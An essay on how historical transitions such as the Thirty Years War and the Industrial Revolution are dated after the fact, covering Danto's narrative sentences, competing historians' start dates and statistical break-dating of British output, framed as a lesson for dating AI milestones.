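# How transformative transitions are dated after the fact, and what this means for AI milestones

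## What it means to put a date on a transition

Historians divide the past into named periods, such as the Renaissance, the Industrial Revolution and the Cold War, and give most of them a beginning and an end, a practice called periodisation. Geologists do much the same with the history of the Earth, and economists search old statistics for the years in which growth changed pace. Forecasters of artificial intelligence now try to predict the year in which AI will reach some future milestone, often "transformative AI", which means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

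Scholars still disagree about when the Industrial Revolution, the Anthropocene and the Great Acceleration began. The Anthropocene is a proposed geological epoch of human influence on the Earth, and the Great Acceleration is the surge in human activity and its environmental effects that many researchers place around 1950. Better evidence would settle only a small part of these disputes, because scholars mostly measure different things, require different amounts of change, or disagree about who should decide.

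Dating a transition is difficult partly because it requires hindsight. We mark off a period because of what followed its start, so anyone who dates that start must know what followed. People alive in the period's first year did not know this and, according to a well-known argument, could not have known it.

### What nobody could know in 1618

The American philosopher Arthur Danto published this argument in the 1960s, using the example "The Thirty Years War began in 1618." Historians now agree on the war's dates, according to Wilson's *The Thirty Years War 1618-48*, a review of recent books on the subject. It began on 23 May 1618, when Protestant rebels in Prague threw the emperor's officials out of a window, and ended with the treaties of Westphalia on 24 October 1648. Bystanders who saw the officials fall could not see that a thirty-year war had begun, because the thirty years had yet to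 happen.

Danto called such statements narrative sentences, which he defined as sentences that refer to at least two events at different times but describe only the earlier one. Van den Akker discusses this definition at length in *Knowledge and Narrative*. The sentence about 1618 describes what happened in Prague, but it is true only because of what happened up to 1648. Similarly, a neighbour watching Jones dig could not have reported that "Jones planted a prize-winning rose", because the rose had not yet won a prize. "The Industrial Revolution began in year X" is also a narrative sentence, whatever the year.

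More information about 1618 would not have helped. To show this, Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler, a witness who knows everything that happens as it happens, including what people are thinking, and writes it all down immediately. The Chronicler's record of 1618 would be complete and accurate, but it would not contain the sentence about the Thirty Years War.

Writing from the time fits the argument. Wilson cites Andreas Kothen, a town councillor who wrote in 1648 that he would have arranged his affairs differently had he known that the comet of November 1618 meant thirty years of war. In *The Thirty Years War* (Lind, Haude and colleagues, 2018), five historians debate whether the war was inevitable. Mario Rizzo holds that most people on the eve of the war expected no conflict at all, and certainly not one that long. Gunner Lind thinks a war that long was still unlikely when the fighting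 was well under way, but that in 1610, or even 1600, one could safely have predicted another big war before long.

So the same event was foreseeable as "a big war" but not as "a thirty-year war". *What did Danto show?*, a recent paper, quotes Louis Mink, another philosopher of history, making the general point that every event may be predictable under some description but is unpredictable under others. This is perhaps the most useful point in this discussion for forecasters, because it means that the wording of a question partly determines whether anyone can answer it in advance.

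Van den Akker distinguishes predicting something from having correctly predicted it. In 1965, a reader might have had good grounds for predicting that Danto's new book, *Analytical Philosophy of History*, would become a classic. By 1985, the claim that it was a classic rested on other evidence, such as that year's new edition. "She correctly predicted it" is itself a narrative sentence, and someone has to establish its truth later, from evidence that did not exist when she made the prediction.

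According to *What did Danto show?*, very little of this is peculiar to history. In the paper's example from biology, a population of animals splits in two, and no biologist can tell whether a new species has begun to form until many generations have passed. The paper also distinguishes two reasons we need hindsight. Sometimes the outcome is not yet fixed, as with the species. At other times everything is already in place, but the observer lacks the concept for it. In 1831, for example, Charles Darwin spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley and missed the scored rocks and moraines that glaciers had left all around him.

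The paper concludes that none of this has much practical importance, since everyone knows that unsettled matters have to wait. That seems right for historians, but less so for people who want to date a change while they are living through it, because what they can do depends on why they can't date it yet. No amount of measurement in 1618 would have revealed how long the Thirty Years' War would last, but Darwin would have seen the valley differently that same afternoon if he had had the idea of a glacial valley.

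### One name for many events

To date a period, someone must decide which events belong to it, as well as know what came later. The British philosopher W. H. Walsh called this step colligation. He had asked in *The Intelligibility of History* (1942) whether the parts of history can be intelligibly connected, and he returned to the question in a 1951 book. *W. H. Walsh's philosophy of history* (2011) summarises that book's view of colligating an event as locating it in a larger process within which it makes sense. A new spinning machine, a canal and a rise in the number of factory workers are separate facts until someone presents them as parts of an industrial revolution.

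Walsh borrowed the term from William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher of science. Kuukkanen writes in *Philosophy of History and Historiography* that Whewell meant an act of thought that binds separate facts together by adding a conception to them. The usual example is the recorded positions of Mars, which are a scatter of points until an astronomer draws an ellipse through them.

Philosophers disagree about whether historical groupings are like the ellipse. Realists hold that the past has structures of its own and that a good grouping matches one of them. Constructivists hold that a grouping does not exist until a historian makes it, and that the same material always allows several. The constructivists' best evidence is the number of groupings historians have tried, including some, like the "Scientific Revolution", that many later gave up. Realists can answer that lasting agreement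 among historians suggests they got something right, though groupthink can also produce agreement. Kuukkanen, who leans towards the constructivists, suggests judging groupings by qualities such as coherence and scope, which can show that some are better than others without showing that one is uniquely correct. Understanding dates does not require settling this disagreement, only recognizing that more than one grouping can be defensible and that changing the grouping can change the date.

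The dates of the Thirty Years War depend heavily on which conflicts historians group together. Sutherland (1992), in *The Origins of the Thirty Years War and the Structure of European Politics*, calls the war a "largely factitious conception" that has become an "indestructible myth". To the Dutch, the fighting in Germany was part of the Eighty Years War, which started with their revolt against Spain and also ended in 1648. Adopting the Dutch grouping moves the beginning back by fifty years without changing the date of any battle. France and Spain went on fighting each other for another decade after 1648. The consensus that Wilson reports is therefore among people who have already accepted the grouping.

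Kuukkanen points out that a term like "the Renaissance" names one individual thing rather than a class with membership rules, such as a species. If "the Industrial Revolution" is a term of that sort, the name alone provides no test for whether another change is comparable to it. Anyone who uses the Industrial Revolution as a yardstick has to choose the respect in which the two changes should be alike.

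### Three kinds of date

People who argue about "the date" of a transition often mean different things by it. The *onset date* is when a process began that was later judged important. Statements about onsets are narrative sentences, so they always depend on what happened afterwards.

The *threshold date* is when a chosen measure first passed a chosen level. An observer can note it as it happens if someone has already chosen both the measure and the level, and the figures arrive promptly.

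The *recognition date* is when observers could have known, or agreed, that the transition had happened. For the Thirty Years War, this came quickly. Parker, in *Reading History*, found that an English weekly, *The Modern Intelligencer*, began a series on "the late Thirty Years' War in Germany" in February 1649, less than four months after the peace, and already divided the war into Bohemian, Dutch and Danish phases. Recognition can take much longer for an industrial revolution, because no public treaty marks its end as one can for a war.

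Three more terms describe tools for finding or setting such dates. A *marker* is one observable sign that researchers choose to represent a larger change. For example, some geologists have used plutonium in lake mud as a marker of human influence on the whole planet. A *structural break* is a point at which the trend of a data series changes lastingly, according to a statistical model. *Resolution criteria* are the written rules for scoring a forecasting question.

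### One curve, several dates

An invented example shows how far apart these dates can be even when nobody disputes the facts. Suppose a country's output grows by 0.2% a year until year 100. After that, the growth rate rises by 0.02 percentage points every year, to 0.22% in year 101 and 0.24% in year 102, until it reaches 2% and stays there. When did the transition happen?

| Rule for dating the transition | Year |
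|---|---|
| The growth rate begins to rise | 100 |
| Growth in a single year reaches 1% | 140 |
| Average growth over the past 20 years passes 1% | 150 |
| The quantity is twice as large as in year 100 | about 174 |
| Growth reaches its peak of 2% | 190 |

Every row applies a different rule to the same data, and the resulting dates span ninety years. Year 100 is the onset, and the other rows are threshold dates for different measures or levels. The 20-year average lags the yearly figure by about ten years because it still includes the slower growth of earlier years. The level of output lags further because growth takes time to accumulate. In year 140, when yearly growth has quintupled, output is only a little over a quarter larger than in year 100. Output doubles by year 174, 74 years after the onset. At the old rate of 0.2% a year, doubling would have taken about 347 years.

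Danto's point applies to the first row. In year 100 growth is 0.2%, as it has always been, and a perfect chronicler of that year would have nothing unusual to write down. Year 100 counts as the onset because of the eighty years that follow it. If growth had crept up for ten years and then slipped back, nobody would later have picked out that year.

A recognition date also requires an assumption about how noisy the figures are. Suppose yearly growth varies around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, because of harvests, wars and bad bookkeeping. The average of 20 such years then has a standard error of about 0.45 points. A cautious observer who waits until the average is two standard errors above the old 0.2% should expect to wait until about year 155, more than half a century after the onset. With half as much noise, the wait would end in about year 132. Real records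 are harder to use because later scholars keep revising them, as with the estimates of British growth before and during industrialisation.

A statistical test for a structural break still requires a choice of rule, because the person running it must assume what shape the change took. Suppose a statistician in year 190 has the same smooth curve, without noise, and assumes that growth jumped once from a lower average to a higher one. The jump that best fits the record by least squares falls in about year 133. If the test is repeated in year 290, after another century of 2% growth, the jump moves to about year 145, although no figure for the earlier years has changed. A statistician in year 190 who assumes that growth bent upwards instead of jumping gets year 100 exactly.

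Forecasters face the same choice in advance. If one predicts "year 140" and another predicts "year 174", they may expect the same curve and only be using different rows of the table. Unless they write the rule down as resolution criteria before the event, each can later pick the row that makes their forecast look right.

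## The Industrial Revolution: the dates historians chose

English writers took about a century to settle on a name for the Industrial Revolution, whereas the Thirty Years War had its name within four months of the peace. Historians still disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, with proposed starting dates ranging from the 1540s to the 1780s.

### A French name for an English event

The term "industrial revolution" came from France. Komlos (2003), in *The Industrial Revolution as the Escape from the Malthusian Trap*, notes that people wrote in 1799 that an industrial revolution had begun there. Coleman (1989), in *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution*, traces the phrase from the 1820s, when French writers used it mostly as a figure of speech, with their own political revolution in mind. They applied it, for example, to the new spinning machines in Rouen. In 1837 the economist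 Adolphe Blanqui wrote that the industrial revolution had taken possession of England. Two years later a Belgian, Natalis Briavoinne, devoted a chapter to the subject and thought the revolution had taken definite shape in England by 1770.

Friedrich Engels turned the phrase "industrial revolution" into the name of a great historical event. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England*, published in German in 1845, he argued that the steam engine and the textile inventions had caused an industrial revolution that mattered as much to England as the political revolution had to France. Engels called this "well-known", but it wasn't in England, and Coleman found the term in none of the main English sources Engels used.

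John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that foreign trade could work "a complete industrial revolution" in a country, but only in passing, and in later editions he toned it down to "a sort of industrial revolution". Coleman suggests that the English avoided the phrase because "revolution" reminded them of the French one and "industry" still mostly meant hard work. He admits that it is risky to argue from what people did not write.

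Arnold Toynbee's *Lectures on The Industrial Revolution in England* established the name "Industrial Revolution". Toynbee, an Oxford economist and social reformer, gave the lectures in 1881 and 1882 and died in 1883. His students published them from notes in 1884. Textbooks and evening classes then spread the idea to a much larger public. By 1914, more than half the tutorial classes of the Workers' Educational Association were studying economics and economic history. So the name became standard in English some time between 1884 and the First World War, more than a hundred years after the Industrial Revolution began by almost any dating.

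### Six starting dates

Toynbee began his account in 1760. He thought the essence of the change was "the substitution of competition for the medieval regulations" that had governed how people produced and shared wealth. That would be hard to date to a single year. Enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, is easier to date. Toynbee gives two figures for the land enclosed between 1710 and 1760, about 300,000 acres and about 555,000 acres. For the eighty-odd years after that, he gives a figure of nearly seven million. Even if the higher of the two earlier figures is right, enclosure was more than seven times as fast after 1760 as in the fifty years before.

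Toynbee's other evidence points to years other than 1760. Population growth doubled from 3% a decade to 6% after 1751, and rose to 9% in the 1780s. He placed the introduction of the factory system in 1785, when Boulton and Watt built a steam engine for a cotton mill and Richard Arkwright's patent expired. He also wrote that Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*, published in 1776, appeared "on the eve" of the Industrial Revolution, which is hard to reconcile with a start in 1760. Toynbee seems to have picked 1760 more because it was a convenient point from which to describe the old system than because anything in particular happened that year.

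His date went unchallenged for about fifty years, according to Deane's *The First Industrial Revolution* (1965). Then the American historian John Nef traced large-scale industry back to the sixteenth century. He wrote of an "early industrial revolution" between 1540 and 1640, with bigger works and new techniques in several trades. His main evidence was coal. English output grew from about 0.2 million tons a year in the 1550s to 3 million in 1680, or about 2.2% a year for 125 years. That is fast even by the standards of the later revolution, but coal was only one industry and it started from very little. Komlos quotes a reviewer, E. Lipson, who was happy to see 1760 lose its special status but warned against replacing it with 1558, the year of Elizabeth I's accession. Nef later accepted the point.

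Other historians looked in the statistics for the point when growth sped up. T. S. Ashton wrote that nearly all the surviving figures for industrial output show "a sharp upward turn" after 1782. Over half of the eighteenth century's growth in coal shipments came in its last eighteen years, as did nine-tenths of the growth in cotton exports. These shares are a little less striking than they look, because something that grows by a steady 2% a year for a century will have over a third of its total increase in the last eighteen years. Ashton was also measuring from a low point, since the American war had caused a slump in trade in 1781. Growth probably did accelerate, especially in cotton, but the choice of 1782 makes the change look sharper. Ashton distrusted the word "revolution" and kept it only because everyone else used it.

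The German economist Walther Hoffmann arrived at nearly the same date with an explicit threshold. He compiled an index of British industrial output and found that its growth first exceeded 2% a year in about 1780.

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's 1962 estimates of the output of the whole economy are harder to reduce to one date. According to a school history guide, *The Historiography of the Industrial Revolution*, they put the start in the 1740s. Berg and Hudson (1990), in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, emphasise that Deane and Cole saw long, faltering growth from the late seventeenth century which gathered momentum from the 1780s. The two readings are compatible if growth picked up in the 1740s and again, more strongly, in the 1780s. In her own textbook, Deane starts from the middle of the eighteenth century but reports that her colleagues conventionally chose the 1780s.

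The American economist W. W. Rostow gave the most precise dates. In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, Rostow (1959) divided economic history into five stages. The third was the "take-off", a short period after which growth sustains itself. He dated the British take-off "from, say, 1783", and in his book of the following year he ended it in 1802. One of his tests for a take-off was that productive investment should rise from about 5% of national income or less to more than 10%.

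Britain appears to have failed this test. Komlos reports that saving in England rose from 5.7% of national income in 1760 to 7.9% in 1801. Investment differed somewhat from saving because foreigners also invested in Britain, but it looks very unlikely that investment doubled within Rostow's twenty years. In 1978 Rostow extended the take-off to 1830 and called the period up to 1802 an "initial surge".

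| Historian | Start | What the date depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nef | about 1540 | Coal output and large works |
| Deane and Cole | 1740s, with a second upturn in the 1780s | Estimated total output |
| Toynbee | 1760 | Competition replacing regulation; enclosure |
| Hoffmann | about 1780 | Industrial growth above 2% a year |
| Ashton | after 1782 | Upturn in most industrial and trade series |
| Rostow | 1783 | Investment share and self-sustaining growth |

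Nef's date marks an onset, Hoffmann's is a pure threshold date, and Ashton's is an informal version of a structural break. Deane thought the disagreements were matters of method and emphasis "rather than disputes about what actually happened in history". That is mostly right for Nef and Ashton, who could each accept the other's figures. It is less true of Rostow, who made a testable claim about investment that was apparently false.

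### Was there a revolution to date?

Some historians think it is a mistake to date the Industrial Revolution at all. The best known is Rondo Cameron, who had been attacking the term since 1981. In *La révolution industrielle manquée*, Cameron (1990) calls the term "a misnomer without scientific basis" and a catchphrase spread by "a youthful, naive social reformer, not a scholar", meaning Toynbee.

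This argument is weak. Even if Toynbee was naive, the name he popularised could still be a good one, and he got it, directly or indirectly, from writers who had been using it for decades. Cameron's better argument is that the change was too slow and patchy to be called a revolution. Plenty of evidence supports this. Komlos, who disagrees with Cameron's conclusion, points out that the modern sector employed fewer than 20% of workers as late as 1841, and that three of the four largest employers in the middle of the century were farming, domestic service and building. Fifty years into the upswing, British industry still got most of its power from falling water.

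Michael Fores argued in 1981 that the Industrial Revolution did not happen, and J. C. D. Clark wanted to add it to a list of spurious revolutions. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein concluded that there had been technological revolutions between 1550 and 1750 and again after 1850, but none in between.

Coleman thought that something distinctive had happened in Britain from the late eighteenth century, so he was not an ally of these sceptics, even though he called the Industrial Revolution a myth. He used the word as anthropologists do, for a story that expresses what a society believes about itself and may be largely true. He disliked other people's "industrial revolutions", which by then went back to the Bronze Age, because they made the term less meaningful. He complained that the statistical historians had managed to "squash the Revolution into evolution" by looking only at what they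 could measure.

Komlos replies to Cameron that eighty years is slow for a political revolution, but that the Industrial Revolution should be compared with the thousands of years of economic history before it, and on that scale it was fast. He also thinks the low growth rates are weaker evidence against a revolution than they look, because the British population was growing very quickly at the time. In earlier centuries such growth had ended in hunger and disease, and this time it did not. On this view, historians should date the point at which a growing population stopped running into the limits of its food supply, even if output per person did not rise much.

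### What an average can hide

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson wrote the fullest reply to the gradualists, first as a 1990 working paper and then as a 1992 article of the same name. They were responding in particular to Nick Crafts and Knick Harley's new, much lower growth estimates. They doubted the estimates but, more interestingly, argued that even accurate national totals could fail to show a revolution.

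Berg and Hudson's clearest example is the wool industry. British wool output grew by 150% over the eighteenth century, or only about 0.9% a year, while Yorkshire's share of it rose from around 20% to around 60%. If national output was 100 in 1700, it was 250 in 1800, with Yorkshire's part rising from 20 to 150 and the rest of the country's from 80 to 100. Yorkshire therefore grew at about 2% a year and the rest of the country at about 0.2%, so the national average describes neither. Berg and Hudson argue that Yorkshire could not have grown like this just by doing more of the same, and that it needed new kinds of cloth, new sources of credit and new ways of organising the work.

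Similarly, they argue that historians had estimated productivity and living standards mainly from the records of adult men, although women and children probably made up a larger part of the manufacturing workforce in these decades than at any time before or since. Employers tried out new machines and forms of discipline on women and children first. The original spinning jenny had a horizontal wheel that suited the posture of a child between nine and twelve. Men who were replaced by women and children often ended up on poor relief, so a drastic change in who did the work could have little effect on the national figures.

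Growth does not track technology very well either. Berg and Hudson, citing the economic historian Joel Mokyr, note that paper and wool were mechanising but growing slowly, while coal mining and construction grew at a good pace with mostly manual methods. They also reject the division of the economy into a small modern sector and a stagnant traditional one, because the same people often worked in both. Cotton manufacturers spun yarn by steam in factories and sent it out to handloom weavers. Peter Stubs of Warrington kept an inn and made files, which he hardened with carbon from the dregs of his beer barrels.

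New technology may even hold the figures down at first. Early machines broke down often and soon went out of date, and workers needed time to learn to use them. Berg and Hudson cite evidence that productivity growth in England picked up about forty years after patenting did. If that is right, historians who date the revolution by invention will place it earlier than those who date it by productivity, without either group being wrong.

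Berg and Hudson's point about Yorkshire seems hard to dispute, and it shows that slow national growth is compatible with very fast change in some places. Their argument about missing data is less convincing. They are right that the estimates left out whole industries, and that the occupational figures behind them could be wrong by as much as 60% for some large groups. But errors of that size can go in either direction, so they don't establish that growth was fast. Berg and Hudson also don't offer a start date. They write of "the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries", and a regional approach would presumably give a different date for each region, and none for places like East Anglia that did not industrialise.

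### What people noticed at the time

Berg and Hudson also cite people who lived through the period. Early in the nineteenth century the statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote that nobody could contemplate the previous thirty years of British manufacturing "without wonder and astonishment". In 1820 the mill owner and reformer Robert Owen described an enormous increase in productive power "during the last half century in particular", and added that the working classes had become worse off. Owen's half century began in about 1770, the year Briavoinne later chose as the start. According to an essay on the website NINES, Arthur Young, who wrote about farming and travel, saw "a revolution" developing in wool manufacture as early as 1788.

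E. A. Wrigley, a historian of population and energy, has argued that the great economists largely missed what was going on around them and expected the limited supply of land to end growth. Smith is the usual example. Hardy (2016), in *The making of Industrial Britain*, finds no late eighteenth-century take-off in *The Wealth of Nations*. Smith thought commerce and manufactures had been "continually advancing" since the reign of Elizabeth I. The merchant Joshua Gee had given much the same chronology in 1729, and in 1764 Adam Anderson wrote that progress had "not been sudden, but gradual", and had quickened from 1640.

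Whether Smith missed the Industrial Revolution depends on when it began. If it began in 1783, he could not have missed it in 1776, when Arkwright's water frame was seven years old and no cotton mill had a steam engine. If it began in 1760, he was slow to notice. If Nef was right, Smith noticed the change and later generations forgot it. Recent work on occupations gives Nef's view some support. Hardy cites an estimate that manufacturing and building already employed nearly 38% of working people in about 1710, so the move out of farming must have started long before.

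Smith's successors are harder to excuse on grounds of timing. Thomas Malthus published his essay on population in 1798 and David Ricardo his *Principles* in 1817, by which time the mills were impossible to overlook. Ricardo did see that machines could put people out of work, and Berg and Hudson use this idea to explain why the benefits took so long to appear in the figures. These writers mainly lacked a reason to think that the growth would last, and nobody in 1817 had evidence that it would. This was Danto's problem again, because a visitor to Manchester could see that cotton was booming but not that the boom was the beginning of two centuries of rising output.

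Hardy places the shift in perception between the 1780s and the 1840s, but it was uneven. A history of commerce published in 1805 reprinted Anderson's gradualist account with few changes. In the East Midlands, local historians continued to trace the region's industry to William Lee, who invented a knitting frame in 1589.

### Each generation's Industrial Revolution

David Cannadine (1984) argued in *The present and the past in the English industrial revolution 1880-1980* that historians kept changing their minds about the Industrial Revolution because each generation described it in terms of its own economy. Toynbee's generation worried about urban poverty and wrote about social disaster. Historians between the wars lived through slumps and wrote about booms and slumps. After 1950, growth was the fashionable subject, and historians treated the revolution as the first example of it. When growth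 faltered in the 1970s, they began to find that it had been slow in the eighteenth century too.

Several of the historians were open about this. Toynbee told his students to study the past with "a vivid sense of the problems of your own time", and defended this as a principle for selecting facts, not for twisting them. Deane wrote in her preface that she and her colleagues had been looking at the past through "development spectacles", and hoped that the British case would help countries struggling to industrialise. Rostow subtitled his book *A Non-Communist Manifesto*. Cannadine recalled in the London Review of Books that the theories of development economists had prompted the post-war historians to look for lessons in Britain's industrial past. Trade policy had played a similar role before 1914. Howe's *State versus Market in the early historiography of the Industrial Revolution* describes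 how a new school of historical economists then attributed Britain's early industry to protective tariffs, while most economists held, with Toynbee, that industry had taken off only once such controls were largely gone.

The pattern fits the themes better than the dates. It explains why Rostow wanted a short, sharp take-off that poor countries could copy, but it is not obvious why Nef, writing in the Depression, put the start in the 1540s. The 1980s are also a problem, because people living in the same economy took opposing views of the Industrial Revolution. Coleman describes Margaret Thatcher's government celebrating it as a triumph of free enterprise while economic historians were reducing it to almost nothing.

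We also can't tell from Cannadine's argument which generation was right. Historians who lived through slow growth may have been quicker to suspect that their predecessors had exaggerated, but they could still be right. The only way to find out was to recalculate the output figures.

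## The Industrial Revolution: the dates found in growth statistics

Nick Crafts and Knick Harley recalculated Britain's output figures, first separately in the early 1980s and then together in 1992. They concluded that growth during the Industrial Revolution had been much slower than Deane and Cole had thought. This weakened the case for a sudden take-off in the 1780s. Economists also began looking for the start of growth in earlier centuries, because if Britain grew slowly after 1760, it must already have been fairly rich by then.

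### From slower growth to earlier growth

*Localized or Generalized Growth?* (Pereira, 2010) compares the two sets of estimates. Deane and Cole thought growth had risen from less than 1% a year to 3.4% in the 1780s. Crafts and Harley put it at 0.6% a year before 1780, 1.4% from 1780 to 1800 and 1.9% from 1800 to 1830.

Part of the difference comes from the price index. Deane and Cole estimated real output by dividing national income in money by a price index. According to *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019), the index they used was unsuitable and made growth in the early nineteenth century look much too fast. For example, if money income stays the same while the index falls by half, real output appears to double. But if prices actually fell by only a quarter, output rose by only a third.

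The growth rate of an industrial index also depends on how much weight each industry is given. If cotton grows by 8% a year and everything else by 1%, industrial output grows by 1.7% a year when cotton counts for a tenth of the total, but by 3.1% when it counts for three tenths. Hoffmann's index and Crafts and Harley's use different weights. Pereira found that industrial growth in the late eighteenth century rose to 3.4% a year in Hoffmann's index but to only 1.7% in Crafts and Harley's.

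Economists know output at the end of the period better than at the beginning, so they work backwards, and lower growth rates imply a richer past. In the early 1980s, according to Crafts, the standard figures showed output growing by 1.1% a year from 1761 to 1800 and by 2.7% from 1801 to 1830. The current figures are 0.85% from 1760 to 1780, 1.48% from 1780 to 1800 and 1.62% from 1800 to 1830. If output in 1830 is set at 100, the old rates imply about 45 in 1800 and 29 in 1760, while the current rates imply about 62 and 39. Both calculations use the same population for 1760, so the average Briton that year was about a third richer by the current figures than by the old ones.

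That doesn't prove that growth began before 1760, since Britain might have been that rich for centuries. To show that it did, economists also needed evidence that the country had once been poorer, which required figures going back to the Middle Ages.

### Six centuries of output

Stephen Broadberry and four co-authors published such figures in 2015, estimating gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services a country produces, for every year from 1270 to 1870. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry 2022) explains their method. For farming, they multiplied acreage by yields and herd sizes by output per animal, using first the accounts of medieval manors, then inventories of farmers' estates, then modern farm accounts. The manorial records stop in 1492 and the inventories start in 1553, so the team estimated farm output for the gap from prices and wages.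 For industry, they used evidence such as exports of woollen cloth, the capacity of blast furnaces and the number of books published. The evidence for services is thinner, and they assumed that housing and domestic service grew in line with population.

GDP per person grew slowly, by an average of 0.13% a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870. The figure for 1086 is a further estimate from the Domesday Book. Income doubles in about 530 years at the first rate and about 145 years at the second. Broadberry dates a new phase of growth from around 1650.

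He also thinks the Industrial Revolution had more to do with the economy shrinking less often than with it growing faster. GDP per person grew a little more slowly in the first half of the nineteenth century than in the decades after the Black Death, the plague that reached England in 1348, or after the Civil War of the 1640s. In those earlier periods the population was falling, which left more land for each survivor. In the nineteenth century incomes rose while the population was growing very fast, and Komlos also thought this was what was new about the period. Years when the economy shrank became rarer gradually after 1700, so a historian who dates the revolution by their disappearance will not find a single starting year.

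The new GDP figures confirm those of Crafts and Harley, as Crafts says, but the check is only partly independent because Broadberry's team used Crafts and Harley's own index, with some additions, for industry after 1700.

### Fitting a line that bends

To find dates in a series like this, economists can fit a segmented trend, which is a line made of several straight pieces. The method has four steps:

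1. Take the logarithm of GDP per person in each year. On a logarithmic scale, steady percentage growth is a straight line, and the slope of the line is the growth rate.
2. Choose the years in which the slope may change.
3. Fit the line that comes closest to the data. It may bend in the chosen years but may not jump.
4. Add up the changes in slope to get the growth rate in each period.

As an equation, this is x = μ + βt + δ₁D₁ + δ₂D₂ + … + u. Here x is the logarithm of GDP per person, μ is a constant, t is the year and β is the initial growth rate. D₁ is the number of years since the first break (zero before it), δ₁ is the change in the growth rate at that break, and u is the gap between the line and the actual figure. The growth rate is β + δ₁ after the first break, β + δ₁ + δ₂ after the second, and so on.

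Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted this model to Broadberry's series, which they extended to 1913. They added two breaks, in 1348 and 1352, for the Black Death, which killed nearly half the population and left GDP per person permanently about 36% higher. Apart from that jump, they found four periods:

| Period | Change in growth rate (percentage points) | Growth of GDP per person, % a year | 95% confidence interval |
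|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1663 | | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.06 |
| 1663–1707 | +0.82 | 0.84 | 0.68 to 1.00 |
| 1707–1822 | −0.57 | 0.27 | 0.21 to 0.33 |
| After 1822 | +0.76 | 1.03 | 0.97 to 1.09 |

Growth began in the 1660s, slowed for more than a century that included most of the classic Industrial Revolution, and reached a modern rate only after the Napoleonic Wars. A reader who had only this table would probably not pick out the 1780s as special.

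Crafts and Mills chose the break years by eye, starting from the account by Broadberry's team. They point out that the automatic methods for choosing breaks were not designed for segmented trends. These methods also tend to assume that one year's deviation from the trend is unrelated to the next year's, which is clearly false here. This is a fair defence, but the resulting confidence intervals for the growth rates are too narrow, because they treat the break years of 1663, 1707 and 1822 as known. The 1707 break also comes soon after a change in the data, which cover England up to 1700 and Great Britain afterwards. Crafts and Mills took the series as reliable, so they did not examine whether this change affected the result.

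Their other method, which fits a smooth trend that can bend a little every year, shows how much of the precision comes from the model. With this method, the standard error of the growth rate was about 0.8 percentage points, and no two periods differed significantly at the usual levels. They could not rule out zero growth in the nineteenth century by the usual standard of two standard errors. The uncertainty increased rapidly towards both ends of the record, so they left the first thirty years and the last thirteen out of their charts of growth rates. This matters for recognition dates because people living through a change most want to understand the latest years.

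### A different date for total output

When Crafts and Mills fitted the same kind of model to total GDP instead of GDP per person, they found different break dates. Total GDP grew by 0.60% a year from 1477 to 1781 and by 2.04% a year after that. Industrial output also has a break in 1781, when its growth rose from 0.67% to 2.66% a year. That date is within two years of Hoffmann's 1780, Ashton's 1782 and Rostow's 1783.

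The two sets of dates are compatible because population growth also accelerated in the late eighteenth century. More people produced more goods, so total output grew faster, while output per person kept growing slowly until the 1820s. Many of the historians who chose the 1780s were looking at totals, such as tons of coal or yards of cloth, and that date seems about right for totals.

David Greasley and two co-authors had already looked for breaks in Broadberry's data, with modern figures added up to 2011. According to Crafts and Mills, who call this part of the work "superficial", they allowed exactly two breaks and found them in 1582 and 1853. The longer record may partly explain the 1853 date. With only two breaks in more than seven centuries, and the fastest growth in the last century, the later break has to fit growth in the twentieth century as well as the nineteenth.

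### Does a revolution change the trend or the shocks?

Greasley had a more basic disagreement with Crafts and Mills, about what kind of statistical change would count as an industrial revolution. In 1994 he and Les Oxley argued that the test should be whether shocks to output last. If a crisis cuts output by 10%, a trend-stationary series returns to its old path within a few years, while a difference-stationary series grows from the new, lower level and never makes up the loss. Good shocks also last in a difference-stationary series. The idea has some appeal, since a good harvest raises output for only a year or so, while a new machine can raise it permanently.

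Greasley and Oxley studied industrial output between 1700 and 1913, and reported that shocks had permanent effects from 1780 to 1851 and temporary effects at other times. They concluded that this period was a distinct epoch. Crafts and Mills replied that a revolution should mean a large rise in the trend rate of growth, regardless of how long the effects of shocks last. They also objected that the test depends on the assumed shape of the trend. If output follows a curve and the statistician assumes a straight line, output will drift from the line for decades, which looks like a series of permanent shocks.

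In the newer data, whether shocks to output look permanent depends on the trend one assumes. Crafts and Mills could not reject the hypothesis that shocks to industrial output were permanent when they used a straight trend for 1782 to 1851, which matched Greasley and Oxley's finding. They rejected it decisively when they used a curved trend for 1782 to 1913. Shocks to GDP per person after 1663 also look permanent if one ignores the breaks in 1707 and 1822, but temporary if one includes them.

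This isn't quite conclusive, because a more flexible curve will nearly always leave smaller and shorter deviations. But permanent shocks are still a poor marker of the Industrial Revolution, because Crafts and Mills also failed to reject them for industrial output between 1270 and 1446, when industry was shrinking. A test that gives the same result for both periods can't be measuring what most people mean by an industrial revolution.

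### Reading productivity from wages

In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) wanted to date the growth of productivity, meaning how much an economy can produce from given amounts of land, labour and capital. They avoided estimates of total output for most of the period and worked mainly from wages and population, which they consider among the best-measured series available.

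The simplest model used by Bouscasse and colleagues is w = φ + a − αl, where w is the logarithm of the real wage, a is the logarithm of productivity, l is the logarithm of the number of workers and φ is a constant. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before, and wages fall as the workforce grows. How steeply they fall depends on α. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α by comparing wages and population in the 1340s and the 1360s, before and after the Black Death. They skipped the 1350s because a law of 1351 had tried to hold wages down. Their estimate of 0.70 means that 1% more workers lowers the wage by about 0.7%.

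Once α is known, wages and population together give productivity. An invented example, with everything starting at 100, shows how:

| Situation | Workers | Real wage | Implied productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A plague kills half the workers | 50 | 162 | 100 |
| The population recovers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The population grows further, but wages hold | 120 | 100 | 114 |

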